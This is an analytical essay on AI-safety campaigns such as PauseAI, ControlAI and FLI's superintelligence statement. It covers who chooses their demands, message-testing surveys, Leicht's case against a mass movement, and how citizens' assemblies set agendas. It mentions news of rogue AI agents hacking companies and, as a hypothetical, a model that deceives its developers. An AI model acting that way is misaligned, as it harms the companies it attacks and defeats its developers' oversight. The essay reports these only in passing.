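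In September 2026, the group got the kind of opening it had been preparing for. Jacob Coxon resigned and told the public that AI researchers earnestly believe their technology could kill everyone, just as stories were appearing about rogue AI agents hacking companies. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. Fournes urged everyone working in AI safety to drop everything else for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. He suggested they ask for Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, to announce a summit to agree one. Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to heed the warnings and was ready to work with other countries.

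That response was warmer than the group was used to, but it fell well short of a pause, and in late November its supporters were back in London demanding one. The episode also suggests that outside events help such groups grow, since a resignation and a run of hacking stories brought in more people in a fortnight than three years of recruitment had. PauseAI could fairly reply that its earlier work had given those people a group to join.

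### Who writes the policy

PauseAI defines its job using a scheme from Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist who argued in 2001 that lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens understand the problem and make it respectable to care about it. Reformers work inside institutions, briefing politicians and drafting laws. Rebels force the issue into public view by defying authority. Change agents, the role PauseAI claims, organise ordinary citizens and build coalitions. PauseAI holds marches, as rebels do, but only to show how many people care, and it avoids allies who might turn violent. Its leaders fairly describe Moyer's scheme as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

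PauseAI leaves most of the policy drafting to specialist reformers such as MIRI and ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators. The public's role is to make the policy safe for politicians to adopt. This is a sensible way to get a law passed, but it matters for the elitism critique because much the same people as before choose the aims.

PauseAI bases its view of what politicians need to see on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement impresses people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI uses this to answer the objection that many clumsy letters would persuade nobody. Experienced volunteers can supply the worthiness by meeting politicians and arguing the case well, so the letters only have to be numerous, ask for the same thing, and come from people who cared enough to spend time on them.

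A thousand letters with a thousand different requests would show numbers and commitment but not unity, and a politician couldn't tell what would satisfy the writers. A group that wants to look united therefore has a reason to stop its members from rewriting the demand, even if its leaders would otherwise welcome their ideas.

Fournes defends having a single demand on similar grounds. He argues that people can't rally behind a hedged list of policy options, so a movement needs one simple, concrete request. A precise request also makes it harder for outside political interests to take over the movement. He also thinks a pause is the right policy for a technology this dangerous.

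He also says openly that the pause is a means to an end. The "real product", he says, is a large constituency that understands catastrophic risk, which would also help to win other measures, such as an international AI agency or agreed limits that no developer may cross. In its strategy statement, the group likewise promises to back a better approach if one emerges. This flexibility makes sense if the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, but somebody who joined to demand a pause could end up counted as a supporter of a policy they have never seen.

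The wording sometimes changes. PauseAI lists researching policy and updating its proposal to match among its regular activities. In 2025 it made a small change to its public statement after receiving feedback. So supporters can influence the text, but the leaders decide whether to accept their suggestions.

### Money and numbers

By mid-2026 PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since its founding and was active in more than 15 countries. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, spent $17 million in 2024 alone, and Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at about ten times his own group's. Leading the Future, an American political committee that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with far more, over $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the third quarter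 of 2026, and that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds. Much of the political pressure for AI safety now comes from donors, who can exert it without recruiting members.

PauseAI's protests in Britain have grown since the first in 2023, when two people stood outside Google DeepMind's London office. In February 2026 it marched through London with several other groups and about 300 people, which it called the largest AI safety protest to date. A march on 21 November broke that record, with about 1,000 people, most of them young, walking from the BBC's headquarters towards Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, a report on a separate march two weeks later, identified it as a PauseAI rally. A thousand people is still a small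 crowd for London, and a small fraction of the tens of thousands who had signed up in September.

The money was due to run out in October. Soon after the appeal, Fournes announced a large donation that should last another two months, until about December. If funds did run out, he said, the group would go back to relying on volunteers. The British chapter, which costs about £100,000 a year, had an earlier deadline. Its director, Joseph Miller, wrote that the international body could fund it only until the end of June 2026, after which it would have to raise its own money. Both bodies were still campaigning after their original deadlines, but this doesn't show whether their organisers were still being paid. On 25 November, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described groups of this kind as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates has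 an interest in the claim, having founded one such group, Humans in Control, but the figures are consistent with it.

### Legislators, signatures and a bestseller

ControlAI takes its demand directly to politicians. The demand, stated at the top of its *Superintelligent AI*, is a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In a pilot campaign, ControlAI sent unsolicited emails to members of both houses of the British Parliament and spoke to 70 of them, and 31 agreed to oppose superintelligence publicly. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. This is a strong response to cold emails, and it complicates PauseAI's view that legislators need to hear from voters first. However, signing a statement commits a politician to much less than fighting for a law does.

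ControlAI chose its demand before it sent the first email. Members of the public can help by sending their representatives a template letter. Legislators have more freedom, since they can take ControlAI's warning seriously and then draft a bill it never asked for. They also answer to voters, so starting with them does not in itself make the campaign undemocratic. But the few hundred legislators who gain a say this way already had one.

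Supporters of a mass statement have even less to do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in." More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The organisers wrote the text, and supporters could only sign it or decline. The condition about public buy-in is unusual, though, because it would give the public a veto over lifting the ban. The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or who would decide whether it was strong enough.

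Both organisations and individuals can sign such texts. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. A coalition this wide can show a politician that concern about AI crosses party lines. It is weaker evidence of what individual members think, because a teacher may belong to the union for reasons unrelated to AI.

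*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, is a campaign in book form. Its title sums up the danger, and its proposed remedy is an international halt. Other groups used publicity from the speaking tour for the book to recruit members, and in London PauseAI and ControlAI planned a joint unofficial launch party. The book gives readers far more than a petition does because it sets out its reasoning at length, so they can look for a step that fails. Readers who find one can write a hostile review, but they can't amend the demand. Reading the book also doesn't reliably lead to action. At one point in 2026, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after it.

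The widest coalition so far formed in the United States around a national walkout on 20 October 2026. Its partners included the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Women's March. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable announced that it was time "for the people to determine the future of AI", next to a link to sign a ready-made demand, "Freeze AI Now." KQED reported in *Freeze AI Now* (2026) that protesters at the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters also wanted Congress to introduce more thoughtful regulation, which would leave much for the public, or at least its representatives, to decide.

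### Why campaigners call this democratic

The best argument for these campaigns is that they give weight to opinions people already have. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, according to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But most of these people don't yet treat it as a priority, so politicians can safely ignore them, while companies have lobbyists who think about AI every day. A campaign that gets worried people to write, call and march corrects this imbalance. Experts can't do this for them, because there are too few experts and politicians want to know what ordinary voters think.

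People are also free to join or leave a campaign, and those who dislike one demand can look for another. The marchers who followed Extinction Rebellion to Downing Street on 5 December could call for urgent regulation of AI and a halt to the expansion of data centres independently of PauseAI. Political parties and trade unions also write their programmes in advance, and people rarely call them elitist for it. When campaigns compete for supporters, the supporters have some influence over which demands survive.

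Members also learn from campaigning. The Australian volunteer whose first meeting went badly had spent about six hours on the email that secured it. The chapter now gives newcomers sample emails and offers to send an experienced member with them to their first meeting. A software developer who joined PauseAI in early 2026, after months of listening to podcasts about AI, soon quit his job to volunteer full time. He describes himself as a normal guy who could never have worked in AI safety. The campaign gave people like him a way to take part, which most government consultations have not done.

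Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the campaign against the British slave trade. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how a small number of people, including former slaves, lawyers and members of Parliament, lobbied legislators while building popular support. Their law passed 20 years after they formed a committee. The campaign is a good precedent for a few people setting a demand that the public later adopts, but 20 years is far too long for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

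All this makes a strong case that persuasion campaigns are a legitimate part of democracy, but it answers the complaint about who chooses the aims less well. People can think that AI is moving too fast without supporting a treaty to halt it, so organisers who turn that concern into a demand for a treaty are using their own judgement. The freedom to start a rival campaign helps only people with the time and money to do it.

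### Mobilising and organising

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilising from organising. Mobilising means getting as many people as possible to do a task that somebody else has designed, such as signing a petition or turning up to a march. Organising means developing people's ability to lead and giving them real responsibility, including some say over strategy. Han compared local chapters of two American associations, one concerned with the environment and one with health care, to find out why some kept many more members active than others. The most active chapters did both. Because the associations had established missions, members had more freedom over methods than over goals. To assess agenda-setting power, one must also ask whether members can choose the goals.

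The mass statement and the walkout petition are the simplest forms of mobilising. Firebell, a membership group that Katja Grace proposed in November 2026, would add some organising. People would join by endorsing a set statement that AI is an emergency and a dire threat to humanity. They could then propose ways to "make noise", from dinners to ringing real bells outside AI labs, and vote on one another's suggestions. The statement itself would not change because, as Grace (2026) argues in *Memo*, keeping to a simple statement limits how far the message can drift.

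PauseAI's leaders cite Han and aim to organise. In Germany, an experienced volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people hold their first event and then supports the group until it can survive losing its leader. Local groups can take their activities from the national chapter or try their own, and other groups copy what works. Ideas also travel between countries, and members can improve one another's judgement without waiting for headquarters. When an Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a representative of another chapter who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could use the guidelines as cover, as they had with greenwashing.

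The international body controls the message. Every chapter must adopt the same mission, values and public positions, and may add to them but not contradict them. The international body can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name, and is working towards control of the websites and social media accounts that chapters depend on. Important press enquiries go to its communications director. Until recently, a loose leadership team of about twenty people shaped the group's direction. Since the end of 2025, a small paid executive team has done so, reporting to a board, while senior volunteers and chapter leaders advise through a council. This arrangement gives ordinary members no vote on the demand.

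So the federation falls between Han's two types. It organises members to choose their own methods but mobilises them behind a set goal. In Dahl's terms, members have handed over the drafting of the agenda and cannot take it back, except by leaving. PauseAI US places nearly the same limit on its members. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with all sorts of worries about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions.

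The February 2026 march in London ended with what the organisers called a citizens' assembly. PauseAI reported in its strategy statement that people who had come because of AI's present harms converged on the demand for a pause "of their own accord." By contrast, one participant remembers people sitting at tables of about eight and talking about their concerns, after which somebody at each table summed up and the event closed with one long list. Extinction was on the list because several people had arrived already believing in that risk, and as far as this participant could tell, nobody changed their mind. The groups behind the march had agreed on the demand for a pause before it set off.

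PauseAI could let its members vote on the demand, say once a year, but its leaders would risk members choosing a different one. The founding director of its Australian chapter estimates that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, and says the chapter still works to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction.

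## When the public's priorities differ from the campaign's

When a subject such as data centres comes up, the leaders of PauseAI Australia stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction, even though about half of their recruits care more about other problems. A supporter who went to the February 2026 march in London thought PauseAI did the reverse in Britain. Its speaker never mentioned extinction, and neither did some of the appeals to MPs that this supporter had seen. In both countries, the leaders decide which of their supporters' worries to pass on.

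### What people say they worry about

Most Americans say they are concerned about extinction, far fewer expect it, and very few treat AI as a priority. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though people worry much more about humans using AI to harm each other. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. Jain thinks the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

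Concern about extinction has also begun to divide liberals from conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity. The figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

More people agree about nearer harms. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building more data centres, and even more oppose them in their own communities (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier (TechSpot, 2026). In a 2025 survey of 2,036 people, more than three-quarters wanted rules to keep children safe when they use AI online (Axios, *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds*, 2025). But the public's priorities do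 overlap with the campaigns'. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Human control is close to what PauseAI wants, although somebody could favour it without favouring a treaty.

The most detailed survey comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media and data to make people care about AI risk. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. People rated AI itself as the least serious of today's problems, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*. They also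 expected AI to do the most good in preventing pandemics, one of the areas where specialists in catastrophic risk fear it most. The commenter suggests that they may have been thinking of help with the next Covid. If not, campaigners would have to change people's expectations as well as their priorities.

Campaigners sometimes cite Seismic for a fall in worry about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36% in two years. This figure looks unreliable. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such concern was holding steady at around 60%. Trippenbach and Scala work at Seismic and cited its own report. Seismic also did its fieldwork in a single month, so a two-year fall could only come from comparison with an earlier survey, which may have asked a different question.

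### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk, but they advise campaigners not to lead with it. They point out that years of prominent warnings, including the 2023 statement on extinction, had not produced a mass movement, and that few people even searched online for "AI extinction". They attribute this to three features of human psychology.

People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing beliefs, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then put them off. People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the bias, so a forecast in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feels unrealistic. They respond best to information they can connect with their own lives,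 and they have no experience of an AI takeover.

The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered the bombing of European cities.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages to find out which would work better. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

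Transformer reported that existential risk came last in every demographic group in a Seismic poll, and the paper's abstract makes the same claim about this test. But in the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also ranks the themes against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can drag a theme down the ranking. This happened to mental health, where a line about AI as a therapist did very badly.

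The results fit the third explanation better than the first. If people mainly avoided reminders of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they did moderately well and beat messages about inequality. The success of the jobs theme also calls for some caution, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They thought retraining was their own responsibility.

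Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm, the most mobilising, scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

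The two tests gave the same result on extinction but different results on what should replace it. The American test could not have shown that the environment mattered most, because the environment was not one of its six themes. That omission mattered, since PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans' concern about AI's environmental impact grew over the following year. Like the mothers in Arnstein's playground example, people could rank only the options they were given.

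There is some evidence in favour of the extinction message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about Soares's own book. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, if development went ahead unimpeded, was 70%. But these people had chosen to attend, and the survey measured what they believed rather than what they would do. There is better evidence in the tens of thousands of people who signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in September 2026, after an insider warned that AI could kill everyone. This suggests that a message that does badly in a test can do well when the news makes it believable.

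### A new leaflet for the same aim

None of these researchers asked people what a campaign should be for. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for measures against AI's risks, including the catastrophic ones. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, described the approach to Transformer: "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." Sherman has already chosen the campaign's goal, though the audience has some influence over how he pursues it.

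Message testing informs the people who run campaigns. In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised to publish its results openly and budgeted for briefing materials and a workshop for practitioners. This is a reasonable use of research money, but the people who answer the questions have no control over the campaign.

Seismic's choice of audience raises a further problem. Its analysts sorted its survey respondents into 20 groups and singled out five that were worried about AI or their own jobs and ready to act. Its chief executive, Sander Volten, compared public opinion to a forest and these groups to its "tinder-dry" places. People in one of the five, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", are unusually well educated, follow the news closely and protest more than their neighbours do. A campaign that wants quick results should start with people like these,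 but if it recruits mainly from them, it will do little for people who rarely have a say in politics.

Suppose a campaign wants a legal limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. It finds in tests that parents respond best to warnings about chatbots that pose as children's friends, so it prints those warnings on a leaflet, and 50,000 parents join. A legislator then offers to ban such chatbots for children if the campaign drops its demand for the limit. Most of the parents would probably accept, but the founders would probably refuse. The parents have power over the campaign's aim only if they can make the founders accept the offer. If nobody tells them about it, they have no say in how the founders use their support.

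Often one policy can serve both sides. A law requiring independent tests of models before release might catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as a model that deceives its developers. The campaign can also be honest with parents by printing its proposed limit on computing power on the same leaflet. Parents could then decide whether they support the limit, which deals with the complaint about consent, although the founders would still have written the demand.

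### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* used this difference in priorities to argue against mobilising the public at all. His argument has four steps.

Leicht's argument begins with how little anybody knows about which policies would work. A movement that started in 2023 might have demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, or strict rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Leicht thinks either demand would have been unworkable by 2025, because the methods for building dangerous systems and the strength of Chinese competitors keep changing. Useful demands therefore have to change often.

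He argues that movements can't change what they ask for. People join because of a vague idea and a specific request, and they judge success by whether they get what they asked for. If the leaders then ask for something else, members feel betrayed and the movement splits. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. But nobody can see whether the chance of extinction has fallen, so leaders have no agreed measure to justify a change. Some apparent victories might even do harm. For example, companies that stopped releasing their most advanced models could still use them internally.

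Other causes then take over the campaign. The arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to bring large crowds to protests, so organisers have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, or on plain dislike of technology companies. The people who come for those reasons stay, and their demands are clearer. Politicians can then satisfy the general wish for AI regulation with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

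Finally, support built by a campaign discredits support that already existed. Leicht's example is the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 US senators voted to strike out in 2025. He credits the defeat to popular opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, that senators believed was genuine. He argues that if AI safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the angry phone calls by tracing them to those groups' funders. He adds that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes.

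He also argues that radical activists can help moderates, but only if politicians can tell the two apart. That would be hard in AI safety, where the same few funders may pay for both, so an embarrassing protest could damage a policy organisation that had nothing to do with it.

The Senate vote is weaker support for the fourth step than it looks. Leicht mentions in a footnote that PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, and he thinks opponents of the wider effort couldn't use this against it only because Bannon's campaign was so much larger. So the vote shows that opposition can succeed when senators believe it is genuine, but it doesn't test what happens when they suspect that somebody manufactured it. Bannon's effort was hardly spontaneous either, since he can rouse a large audience. The senators seem to have cared more about whether large numbers of voters shared the opposition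 than about whether anyone had organised it.

Astroturfing means presenting organised or paid-for support as spontaneous. A group that openly recruits members and names its donors isn't astroturfing, though its opponents may well say it is. The danger is greatest for a campaign that hides its aim, for instance by funding a parents' group to talk about chatbots without disclosing who is paying or why. Adapting the message therefore carries a risk that a campaign openly about extinction avoids.

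### The replies

One of Leicht's readers raised a good objection to the second step. Leicht had cited the Brexit campaign as a movement that succeeded with a single request and then couldn't transfer its supporters to anything else. The reader pointed out that much the same coalition has since reassembled under the same leader, with migration and "control" as its themes, and now blames elites for thwarting Brexit. So movements can change their demands, though the reader agreed that this rarely makes for good policy. The Brexit coalition changed its demands because its supporters were still angry, whereas a safety movement would need to do so in response to technical evidence.

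PauseAI's leaders list a takeover of their movement by other causes among the main ways they could fail. Their single demand is one defence against this. They also argue that public concern about AI is rising with or without them, and that if nobody organises it around a pause, people will express it in some other way, possibly a more hostile one.

Leicht has since agreed that a popular movement against AI will probably arise whatever safety advocates do, but he still opposes tying it to extinction risk. He expects that advocates could help make a pause popular but could not ensure it was international, and he thinks a pause in one country alone would do harm. A bill promoted by Senator Bernie Sanders gives some reason to doubt this. It would stop the building of data centres, which many people want for reasons unrelated to extinction. It would also ban the export of advanced American chips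 to countries without laws that protect workers and the environment and guard against AI's existential risks to humanity. In this case at least, a bill with much broader appeal also addresses concerns about catastrophe.

Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Leicht's caution was typical of the AI safety community's "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that the groups that turn up organised will shape them. AI safety groups cannot match the industry's money, so they need allies with power of their own. McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of a disease, which is that a few billionaire investors and executives answer to nobody.

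A coalition gives organised people more influence than an adapted message does. A nurses' union can threaten to leave, so the other members have to take its demands seriously, whereas hardly anyone will notice if a parent who signed up because of a leaflet leaves. Still, McCoy has his own idea of what the protesters are really objecting to, and some of them may only want to keep their jobs. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* similarly argues for treating AI as something that affects "people's material lives", and warns that other methods will fail unless people build power from below.

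"How dare you?" Sherman wrote in reply to Leicht, objecting that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who learns about a danger to everyone's children. He added that people believe their neighbours far more than they believe experts. Leicht answered that he had never said people should stay out of the subject, and that he objects only to building their involvement strategically. If the public cares as much as Sherman thinks, Leicht argued, a movement will form on its own.

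That answer meets the charge of wanting to keep people ignorant. It is less convincing as advice to funders, because people seldom organise themselves without time and money. If funders followed it, the voters with the least time would probably go unheard. But Sherman's argument is limited too, because he defends everyone's right to know about the danger and to have an opinion on it without saying that people who join his cause may change what it is for.

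### Capture from the supporters' side

Leicht calls it capture when newcomers turn a safety movement towards jobs or data centres. From the newcomers' side, this is agenda-setting. They joined, found that they outnumbered the founders, and changed the demand. Dahl's criterion of control of the agenda requires that members of a democratic association be able to do this. The rules that protect PauseAI from capture and keep it focused on extinction, such as a fixed demand that no chapter may contradict, also prevent its members from choosing its aim.

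Some takeovers, however, give supporters nothing. A commenter on PauseAI's strategy relayed a warning that skilled political operators tend to take control of any large body of public support that others have gathered. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to protect the public from railway companies, and which the companies may have ended up using against competitors. AI companies could likewise win seats on the body that decides which research is safe, then stop their rivals' work and continue their own. No ordinary member of a movement would have asked for that, so it matters who changed the demand and whether members had a chance to refuse.

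Supporters can also be wrong. If the warnings about extinction are correct, a movement that drops them in return for cheaper electricity could leave its members far worse off. The founders are entitled to argue this to the members, and to leave and start a smaller group if they lose. But they shouldn't count people who joined because of data centres as supporters of a treaty, and a politician who hears only about extinction is likely to count them that way.

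Opponents of data centres mostly organised without help from the AI safety field. By one count, more than 800 community groups in 49 states are fighting local projects over water, electricity bills and noise. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a data centre. These residents chose the problem and the demand themselves, and some won. Their victories affect where companies build much more than what they train.

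Leicht instead proposes narrow organisations, each speaking for one group of people on an issue that group cares about. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children, and suggests similar groups for workers and artists. If members really choose the issue, such a group could give them more control over its aims than a broad safety movement would. But Leicht recommends these groups partly because they provide "cloud cover and political muscle" for AI safety. A funder who wanted them for that purpose might lose interest in a youth group that voted to campaign about rents.

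## How citizens' assemblies work and who frames their question

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery, who study a public question and make recommendations on it. The ancient Athenians used this method of selection, called sortition, to fill many public offices. In 2004 the government of British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen residents to propose a new voting system, and other governments have since used assemblies to consider abortion, climate policy and assisted dying. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 1,000 assemblies worldwide, of which only about 25 are permanent institutions.

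Choosing an assembly's members by lottery largely answers the complaint that decision-makers are unrepresentative. But the members do not necessarily choose the assembly's aims, because other people make many of the choices before the members first meet.

### Who holds the choice at each step

An assembly begins with a mandate, which sets the question and may specify what will happen to the answer. Whoever commissions the assembly usually writes the mandate. In May 2025 the French president announced a convention on children's daily lives, and the prime minister wrote the letter commissioning it, according to Vie publique's *Convention sur les temps des enfants* (2025). The question was how to structure the different parts of a child's day better. A member who thought overcrowded classes or poor housing did children more harm would have had to fit that concern into an answer about timetables.

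The organisers then run the lottery. For the same convention, any adult in France with a telephone line could receive a call, and CESE, the advisory council in charge, offered pay, travel costs and help with childcare so that fewer people would have to refuse (CESE, 2025). Paris drew 10,000 names from an electoral roll of about 1.35 million for its first assembly, and chose 100 members from those interested. Organisers usually adjust the final group to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. They also decide which list to draw from. As Mehr Demokratie's *Paris* explains, the city's electoral roll left out 16- and 17-year-olds and residents from outside the European Union, so from the second assembly onwards the city reserved five seats for the teenagers and 15 for the non-EU residents.

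Usually only 8 to 13% of the people invited accept, according to Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025). Matching the group to the population on age or education doesn't correct for differences in willingness to take part. Suppose a quarter of the population cares strongly about climate change and 20% of them accept, while only 6% of everyone else does. Overall, 9.5% accept, and people who care strongly make up more than half of the volunteers. Organisers can correct this by asking volunteers about their attitudes and using the answers to balance the group, as the organisers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly did. Small groups can also be unrepresentative by chance. If a population is evenly split on an issue, a random group of 100 could easily contain 58 people from one side. Peixoto argues in *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) that most assemblies are too small to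 be statistically representative, however carefully organisers balance them.

Organisers also usually choose the experts and the reading, often with the help of an advisory board, but members can share this choice. In Paris, members working on homelessness studied the subject for three or four months, then called their own witnesses and asked for more site visits, according to DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*. Studying first matters because new members may not know whom to call.

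Members meet in small groups to discuss what they have heard. A facilitator gives everyone a chance to speak, but also influences how long the group spends on each point and which points it carries forward. In Paris, city employees organise and facilitate the sessions. The city government told members that its staff would help the discussion along without influencing it (Ville de Paris, 2024). They may well succeed, but they work for the government whose policies the members are judging.

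The groups then draft proposals, alone or with lawyers and officials. Officials can tell members what is legal and affordable, but can also talk them out of inconvenient ideas. Members then vote, and they have more control if they can add their own options to the ballot.

Once an assembly delivers its recommendations, the people who commissioned it decide what to do with them. Scotland's government had a legal duty to answer its climate assembly within six months. Pfeffer (2024), in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, reports that a civil-society group organised Germany's assembly and that politicians had made no formal commitment to respond. Even a duty to respond may achieve little. Peixoto points out that governments can send a polite acknowledgement, or adopt the recommendations they already liked and quietly drop the others.

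### Four assemblies compared

| | Who chose the subject | What the authorities had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–17 | Parliament | Consider the report; only a referendum could change the constitution | Voters repealed the ban in 2018 |
| France, climate, 2019–20 | The government | Nothing by law, but the president had promised to pass proposals on unfiltered | 149 proposals, most of them later weakened or dropped |
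| Ostbelgien, since 2019 | A council of citizens, originally chosen by lot | Debate the recommendations and give reasons for any refusal | Recommendations on nursing care, schools and housing, among other subjects |
| Paris, since 2021 | Members for some subjects, the city executive for others | Debate members' proposals in the city council | Two bills written with the city, in 2024 and 2025 |

The Irish parliament set up its assembly in 2016 and gave it five subjects. The first was the Eighth Amendment, a clause in the constitution that gave a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman and so ruled out almost all abortions. The 99 members and their chair, a Supreme Court judge, spent five weekends on it. In the final votes, 87% opposed keeping the clause unchanged, and 64% supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Many politicians had not been ready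 to go that far. A parliamentary committee accepted much of the assembly's report, the government called a referendum, and on 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to repeal the amendment.

(People sometimes credit the same assembly with same-sex marriage. That recommendation came from an earlier convention, and a third of its members were politicians.)

Campaigners, not the members, put abortion on the agenda over several decades, and parliament then decided to refer it to the assembly. But the members had a wide choice of answers, and the answer they gave changed what politicians thought they could propose. Peixoto credits the assembly with influencing the agenda, and the referendum with turning the assembly's proposals into policy.

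French President Emmanuel Macron promised a Citizens' Convention on Climate in 2019, after the yellow vest protests. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The government set that target, but Pfeffer cites the convention as one that was started by the government and still gave its members a great deal of freedom over their proposals. In June 2020 they delivered 149 proposals, including one to make ecocide, or severe damage to the environment, a crime.

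Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations, but he turned down three: a 110 km/h limit on motorways, a 4% tax on large dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. For instance, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, and the law set the limit at two and a half. In spring 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had adopted only about a tenth of the proposals unaltered. The government's count was much higher because it included partial measures. At their last meeting, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

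The French members had more freedom than the Irish ones over what to recommend, but less effect on what happened afterwards. Part of the reason may be that politicians can pick and choose much more easily from 149 proposals than from one. The president had also promised something he couldn't deliver alone, since parliament was free to amend any bill.

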